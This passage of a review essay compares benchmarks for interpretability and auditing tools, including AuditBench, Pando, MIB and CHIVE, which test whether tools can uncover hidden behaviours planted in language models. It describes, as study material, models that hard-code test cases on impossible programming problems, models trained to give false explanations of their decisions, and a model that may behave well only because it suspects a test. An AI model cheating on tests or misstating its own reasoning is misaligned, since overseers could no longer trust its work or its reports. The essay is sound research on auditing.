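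Evaluators also need to check that the models show their planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with the benchmark. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. A subtle behaviour might reasonably fail the first condition, but it is hard to fault an investigator for missing a behaviour that seldom appears.

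The opposite error is also possible, because Llama already had distinctive behaviours before anyone planted one, and the scoring rule gives no credit for discovering those existing behaviours.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool can find the right evidence without helping the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they read the agent's investigations to learn why it occurs.

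Often the agent didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it tended to start the model's replies with words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up the confessions. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

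In other cases the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The agent saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a good clue, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model clearly described how its enthusiasm grew over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

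The gap makes negative results from AuditBench harder to interpret. If an SAE gives no uplift, its output may contain no useful clue, or Claude Haiku 4.5 may have failed to understand the clue. A more capable investigator might do better with the same output. But developers need someone to interpret a tool's output, so a clue that nobody can understand has little practical value.

In its best case, the SAE may have helped mainly by suggesting a subject to ask about, rather than by revealing something hidden. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE it succeeded in 8, after features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each led to success in 15 of 16 runs, so the right prompts could bring out the behaviour.

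### The elicitation confounder

If prompting can reveal a behaviour, a white-box tool may seem to succeed only because the investigator asked better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To measure what the tool adds, researchers need to control what the model says about itself and how many questions each investigator can ask.

The paper puts a limit on how much a tool can add. Suppose a model decides whether to recommend cars. An investigator has seen some of its decisions, D, along with any explanation it gave, V, and must predict its decision Y on a new car, X. The investigator can also see a tool's output, W. Then, for the best possible use of the evidence,

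increase in accuracy from W ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. It is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

To prove the limit, let p be the probability of "yes" before the investigator sees the tool's output. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is correct with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|. If the output changes the probability to q, accuracy can rise by no more than |q − p| on average. By Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| is at most √(K / 2), where K is the KL divergence between the new probability and the old one. The average of K is I. Since the average of a square root is never greater than the square root of the average, accuracy rises by at most √(I / 2) on average.

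With I = 0.005 nats, the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A simple example nearly reaches it. Suppose the investigator has no idea what the model will decide, so p is 50%, and the tool's output moves p to 55% or 45% with equal probability. Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the output supplies 0.00501 nats.

That is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, so even a very slight signal allows a gain of 5 points. The limit is most useful when I is zero, as when a model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely. No tool can then improve on the best prediction, however well it reads the activations.

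Real investigators don't make the best possible use of their evidence, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly. A tool that adds no new information could still help an investigator who overlooked something in the examples.

### Pando's car buyers

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description of a car with ten properties. Five have two possible values each, such as make (Toyota or BMW) and condition (new or used). The other five are numbers, such as price and horsepower.

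Each rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of the properties. Here is an illustrative rule with two:

- If the car is new, recommend it when the price is below $60,000.
- If the car is used, recommend it when the price is below $45,000.

A new black BMW with leather seats at $50,000 gets a "yes", but the same car gets a "no" if it is used. Its colour, brand and seats don't affect the answer.

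The researchers trained the models in three ways. Some learned only to answer yes or no. Others learned to add a true explanation, in this case that the car is new and costs less than $60,000. The rest learned to give the correct decision with a false explanation based on properties that the rule ignores, such as the leather interior and the horsepower. The other two scenarios involve choosing films and judging whether a request violates a policy. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, training method and tree depth. With four tree depths, this makes 720 models.

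The training descriptions used about 1,000 different wordings, and the test used a wording that none of the models had seen. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of test cases, so the presence of the behaviour is much less doubtful than in AuditBench.

Every investigator received the same ten randomly chosen decisions, and most also received one more piece of evidence about those ten. GPT-5.1 used this to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cars. The table shows how often these predictions were correct, averaged over all three scenarios.

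| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

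The model's explanations of itself were the most useful evidence when it had learned to give truthful ones, but when it had learned to give false ones, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with no extra evidence.

Only the two gradient-based white-box tools helped. For gradient attribution, the researchers scored each word's effect on the preference for "yes" over "no" and added up the scores for each property. RelP, the other tool, does something similar with a modified backward pass. On models that gave no explanation or a false one, these two tools raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. None of the others added more than half a point in any column, and circuit tracing reduced accuracy by about 2 points in two columns. Four other ways of presenting SAE features made no real difference.

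Accuracy understates how much the gradient tools revealed. The researchers also used the F1 score to compare the properties named in each written rule with those in the true rule. On models without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%. An investigator could learn that price and condition matter but still not know the price limits, which ten examples seldom reveal. With four properties, every method scored between 57% and 61% on accuracy, so accuracy hardly distinguished them. The tools helped most when examples were scarce. With only three decisions to learn from, RelP's advantage rose to about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one.

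The accuracy gains look less impressive beside another of the paper's baselines, a program that checks many possible decision trees against the ten decisions, keeps those that fit, and takes a majority vote. With no access to the model's internals or explanations, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. That is about as good as gradient attribution, and for models with false explanations it is within 0.2 points of RelP. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't use all the information in the ten examples, so part of a tool's gain might come from making up for weak reasoning instead of adding information. The program does have the advantage of being limited to decision trees, which is the form the rule takes. It was also worse than RelP at identifying the right properties, with an F1 score of 68.0% on models without explanations, so RelP probably does supply information about the rule.

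No investigator in the main comparison received both the model's explanation and a tool's output. The results for models with true explanations therefore show that asking the model works better than using the tools, but they don't directly measure how much a tool would help someone who had already asked.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a property was part of the rule, using the cars' five two-valued properties. The figure was 56% for RelP and 19% for gradient attribution. These gradient methods showed which parts of the car description affected the decision. For the logit lens and the SAE methods, the figure was at most 2.3%. The logit lens showed what the description was about, and 47% of the variation in its scores depended on which property was being scored. It might give "brand" a high score in every model, for example,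 whether or not the rule mentions the brand.

Better prompts did not make up for the weaker tools. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the investigator, including several with SAE features. Its best version was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, a difference within the margin of error.

### Whether failure in an easy setting predicts failure in a hard one

Pando is deliberately favourable to the tools. The rules are short, each description names every property, and public dictionaries already exist for Gemma 2 2B. Zhong and colleagues argue that if a method fails under these conditions, it is unlikely to succeed at the harder job of auditing real models.

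The argument assumes that what is easy for a person is also easy for the method, which is doubtful for SAEs. Pando used published dictionaries that were made before its hidden rules existed, and did not adapt them to the trained models. Such a dictionary may well have features for BMWs and for prices, but there is no reason for it to have one for "the price affects this decision". Scepticism about AI regulation is a more complicated behaviour by ordinary standards, but people write about the subject, so a dictionary is more likely to have features for it.

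The results from planted chat models partly support this. SAEs failed on Gemma's car rules but helped the agent find the bias against regulation in a model 35 times larger, and Anthropic considered interpretability tools essential in its auditing game. In these cases, a method failed in the easier setting but was of some use in the harder one. The evidence is not strong, though, because prompting found the bias against regulation more often than the SAE did, and Anthropic's SAE had an advantage because it was trained on documents about the planted biases.

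Evidence from ordinary behaviours supports the opposite conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including an SAE and an activation oracle. None helped an AI agent predict how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The Pando team found something very similar when they analysed the logit lens and SAE scores.

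I think the argument holds when the harder setting keeps the obstacle that caused the failure. In Pando, the obstacle was that most tools show what a model represents but not which of those representations affect its decision. Making the model larger or the behaviour more complicated doesn't remove that obstacle, so Pando's results are a good reason to doubt these tools when the question is what caused a decision. The results give much less reason to doubt the tools when an investigator doesn't know what to look for and wants a list of subjects to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. If so, these tools could find some audits easier than Pando, although Karvonen and colleagues add that failure on simple behaviours isn't encouraging.

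The success of the gradient tools may not carry over either. In Pando, each property corresponds to a few words in the prompt, so adding up the scores for those words gives a direct answer. But if the model has to infer "this user works at Anthropic" from a long conversation, no single phrase corresponds to that property.

Comparisons between Pando and AuditBench also change many things at once, including the model's size, the task, the number of questions allowed and how the behaviour was trained in. A more direct test would plant a car-buying rule in one copy of a model and a bias against AI regulation in another, and give investigators the same tools and number of questions for each. If SAEs helped with the bias but not the rule, they would have failed in the setting that looks easier to a person.

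## Ordinary models with no planted answer

A planted behaviour gives evaluators a known answer to check against, but in AuditBench the success of the white-box tools depended partly on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Unaltered models avoid this problem, but nobody knows the correct explanation of their behaviour, so evaluators score an explanation by how accurate its predictions are. If someone claims that part of a network or a phrase in a prompt causes an answer, evaluators change it, run the model again, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

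### Scoring a circuit by what it preserves

The 2025 *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*) applies this idea to activations. It covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and a fifth that the developers trained to contain a known circuit.

Researchers had already studied two of the four main tasks extensively. In one, the model names the indirect object, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the other, it adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. The developers chose the remaining two tasks because they had received much less attention. One uses multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and the other uses school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy set and a challenge set.

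Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same multiple-choice question with its options in a different order. To test a circuit, evaluators run the model on the original prompt but set everything outside the circuit to the values it takes on the counterfactual prompt. This pushes the model towards the counterfactual prompt's answer. If the circuit produces the original answer, the model should still score that answer above the counterfactual one.

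Let m be the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's correct answer. Then

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(empty circuit) ) / ( m(full model) − m(empty circuit) ).

In the empty circuit, every component takes its counterfactual value. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for a candidate circuit. The candidate's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the preference for the correct answer. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that reduce this preference. For example, an m of 5.75 gives a faithfulness of 1.5.

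A method usually ranks all the network's connections, so evaluators can cut its circuit to any size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plot a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD would be 0.5. Circuits that matched the model exactly would also have a CPR of 1, but their CMD would be 0. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that help a model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

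Large circuits dominate both scores. Sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of the range, and sizes below 1% make up a hundredth of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the connections or fewer, and everything from 2% up, its CMD would be 0.015, which looks almost perfect. But someone who wants to read a circuit would probably want one of the small ones that failed.

A good score also doesn't mean that a circuit is unique. The exhaustive search of small XOR networks showed that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

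### How the circuit methods ranked

The table gives some results from *MIB*. The first three score columns are CMD, where lower is better. The last column is AUROC on the model with a known circuit, where higher is better.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama | ARC challenge set, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
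| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimates for whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

EAP and its two EAP-IG variants all use gradients. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradients over changes to the input, and EAP-IG-activations averages them over changes to later activations. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across models and tasks. Methods that select whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes these circuits large.

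Exact patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, but it doesn't always perform best. It came first on GPT-2 small, yet on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it did worse than EAP-IG-inputs, scoring 0.49 against 0.02. On the known circuit it did worse than random. It is so slow that the developers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of these poor results. It also changes one connection at a time, and the effect of removing many connections together can be quite different.

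The known circuit was also a poor guide to how information flow routes would do on the ordinary models. This method keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, and it requires no intervention. It tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but did worse than random circuits on Llama's indirect-object task. Someone choosing between the two methods on the known circuit alone would have had no reason to prefer EAP-IG-inputs, which did better on Llama. This doesn't prove that known circuits are misleading, because the two settings have different scoring rules and there is only one known-circuit model.

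Results on the most popular task also overstate how well the methods work on other tasks. On Llama, the leading methods score almost perfectly on the task of naming indirect objects, but the best CMD on the ARC challenge set is 0.18.

A smaller model may be unable to do harder tasks. GPT-2 small names the indirect object correctly 92% of the time, but it answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. One of these questions states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and offers four lettered options. Picking a letter at random would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-2 small probably often fails to give a letter. There is little point in looking for the circuit that answers these questions in a model that can't answer them. The developers therefore scored methods on GPT-2 small only for the indirect-object task, and used only Llama, the largest model, for the ARC challenge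 set.

The methods' success may also depend on how large a circuit the researcher will accept. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a different task to compare circuits from EAP-IG with circuits from ACDC, which searches by repeated patching. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of connections kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed many more connections to do comparably well. Since CMD gives little weight to small circuits, EAP-IG could do poorly at small sizes and still lead the benchmark.

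### Locating a variable

The second half of the benchmark tests claims about where a model stores a particular quantity. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program. For addition, the program adds the last digits, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the first digits. The researcher also proposes where the model's activations hold the carried one.

To check this, evaluators run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the proposed part of its activations with the values from a run on 30 + 47. Only the first sum carries a one, so if the hypothesis is right, the model should lose it and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

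The methods differ in what they swap. Three of them choose from existing units, which are either individual neurons (the separate numbers in an activation), principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or SAE features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions, using the predicted answers as training data. The table gives results for Llama, averaged over layers. The last column comes from an extra task on facts about cities.

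| What the method swaps | Position of the correct option | Carried one | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Neurons | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Principal components | 65% | 37% | 51% |
| SAE features | 56% | 38% | 51% |

DAS trains directly for the score, so its lead isn't surprising. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because the researchers selected both in the same way. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons. This is a serious result for SAEs, whose main purpose is to provide better units than neurons. But it applies only to quantities that researchers have already thought of, and many people use SAEs to discover features they hadn't.

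Low scores are hard to interpret without a known answer. When Gemma-2 2B adds numbers, every method scored between 31% and 33% on finding the carried one, which is no better than chance. The methods may have failed to find it, or Gemma may add without carrying a one. The developers also suggest that the model could store it in a form that isn't a direction. Testing the methods on a model built to run the carrying algorithm would have distinguished a failed method from a wrong hypothesis.

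### Later results on the same benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the benchmark, scored on test data that entrants couldn't see. One team averaged the connection scores from four circuit-finding methods. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43, but CMD stayed at 0.03.

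Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Its circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions its CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. Teams also left out many combinations of model and task, so the competition doesn't support an overall ranking.

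A third team, working on locating variables, added nonlinear steps to DAS. On the private test data, this raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, because the method could learn to compute the variable itself and then get credit for locating it. A simpler version with less room to do this also scored 70%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers still want more controls.

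Overshooting has since become a more obvious problem with CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own circuit-finding method with another recent one, Matryoshka Attribution, and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's CPR lead on the benchmark comes from overshoot. This is a competitor's analysis, but the definition of CPR makes it plausible. A circuit that favours the correct answer twice as strongly as the full model has a higher CPR than one that matches the model exactly, even though it describes the model less accurately.

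CMD avoids that problem but leaves little room for improvement on the easier tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) tested a new method on three tasks where EAP-IG-inputs already had a CMD of 0.05 or lower, and the new method's scores were comparable. Such small differences show little about which method explains a model better.

### Odd behaviours in real conversations

The tasks above have short prompts and one-word answers that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to explain behaviours that nobody had chosen, so they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which searches a model's ordinary replies for strange behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

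They sampled 30 responses to each of about 4,700 prompts, over 90% of which came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. An AI investigator then tried to explain each behaviour. It usually made 10–15 edits to the prompt, sampling another 30 responses after each one to measure how often the behaviour still occurred.

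In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

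Other edits made the explanation more precise:

- With the names `upper` and `lower`, Gemma made the mistake about 57% of the time, and with `range` and `offset`, about 20%.
- When the function appeared without the rest of the script, the rate was about 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible.
- When the investigator added a comment saying what each parameter really did, the rate was still about 73%.

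Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested, even though its step-by-step working was often correct. This explanation of the behaviour is convincing, but it doesn't identify which components of the network are involved, and CHIVE isn't designed to find them.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the investigator's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it otherwise. For example, renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from hypotheses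 the investigator considered worth testing.

The gap between 15 and 50 reduces errors from random sampling. With 30 responses before and after an edit, the standard error of the difference is up to about 13 points, so a measured change of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise. A real change of 30 could more easily be measured as 15. The claims describe edits in general terms, such as changing an athlete to a musician, so each edit can be made in many ways, and some behaviours depend on the exact wording. The researchers therefore had an AI agent carry out each edit again and kept the roughly 90% of claims that gave the same result. They also removed claims with vague causes or edits that changed several things at once. The Gemma set shrank from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

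### Tools that didn't improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. In each test, a predictor (a separate AI model) read the conversation and a proposed edit, could call one of the tools up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

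The table gives AUROC for the claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than a randomly chosen false one.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
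| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. For the Gemma claims, the result was the same when the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of activations the predictor could read. They also had another AI model spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools still didn't help when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out.

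The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Access to a tool changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "it doesn't". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one failure from an earlier run, accurate-sounding descriptions from the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting for an unrelated function elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

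The researchers examined 479 true claims, and the causal relationship was explicit in the NLA's output for only three. Much of what the output revealed was already visible in the conversation.

This may explain why such tools can help with audits of models with planted behaviours but not here. When training has planted a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the prompt, and an investigator can recognise it as out of place. In the `randomNum` example, the names `max` and `min` are already in the prompt, so an investigator can't tell from a description that mentions them whether they caused the mistake.

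### Limits of scoring by prediction

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them. This restriction is reasonable, because editing the prompt would run the experiment that determines the label, and patching or steering the model would come close. But it means the null result doesn't apply to intervention methods. The result also doesn't cover circuit tracing, which might show the causal relationships that the other tools' outputs lacked.

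It is also unclear how much better any tool could have done, because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. On the filtered claims, the trained model was about as accurate as Opus reading the conversation alone. On the unfiltered claims, its AUROC was 0.015 higher than Opus's, mostly because it did better on behaviours with vague causes. This suggests there was some room for improvement on the full set, though perhaps less on the filtered one. A Llama model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so the improvement apparently didn't require access to Qwen's internal state.

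The result is also limited because CHIVE finds behaviours that happen often and that a short edit can switch on or off. Researchers may most want interpretability tools for cases where no such edit is available, for example to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a proxy for those harder cases, arguing that a tool that can't explain behaviour when the answer is available deserves less trust when it isn't.

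The predictors also received a hypothesis and had to judge whether it was correct. In an investigation, somebody has to think of the hypothesis first. A tool that is poor at judging hypotheses could still be good at suggesting them.

### Judging tools by practical use

Some developers of interpretability tools argue that this last role, suggesting hypotheses, is the one that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural-language autoencoder in 2026 and, according to Karvonen and colleagues, recommend it mainly as a source of hypotheses because its outputs aren't reliable enough to trust on their own. On this view, a tool can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using if its suggestions are easy to check and some of them lead to discoveries. Defenders of such a tool can reasonably object to a benchmark that scores every output as though someone would accept it without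 further testing.

They can point to real investigations, such as one into why a model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Engineers don't need a benchmark to confirm this kind of success, because they can check the explanation against the training data.

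Karvonen and colleagues reply that an investigator might have thought of the same cause without the tool. They described the behaviour in four case studies from the NLA paper, leaving out the cause, and asked two Claude models trained before the paper appeared for their five best guesses at it. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In the case caused by faulty training data, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed that cause first in 9 of 10 attempts.

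This weakens the claim that the NLA was needed to think of these explanations, but it doesn't rebut the defenders' whole case. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. Someone also had to notice each behaviour first. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual, which CHIVE doesn't test. Even if a model can include the right cause in a list of five, a tool that helps engineers decide which one to check first could save them time.

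Four published successes can't establish how much time these tools save, because they don't include cases where a tool misled someone, as the NLA did with the Twitch channel. Engineers who use these tools could settle much of the argument by recording every hypothesis a tool suggests, how long each took to check and whether it was correct, and doing the same for guesses from a model that has read only the conversation.
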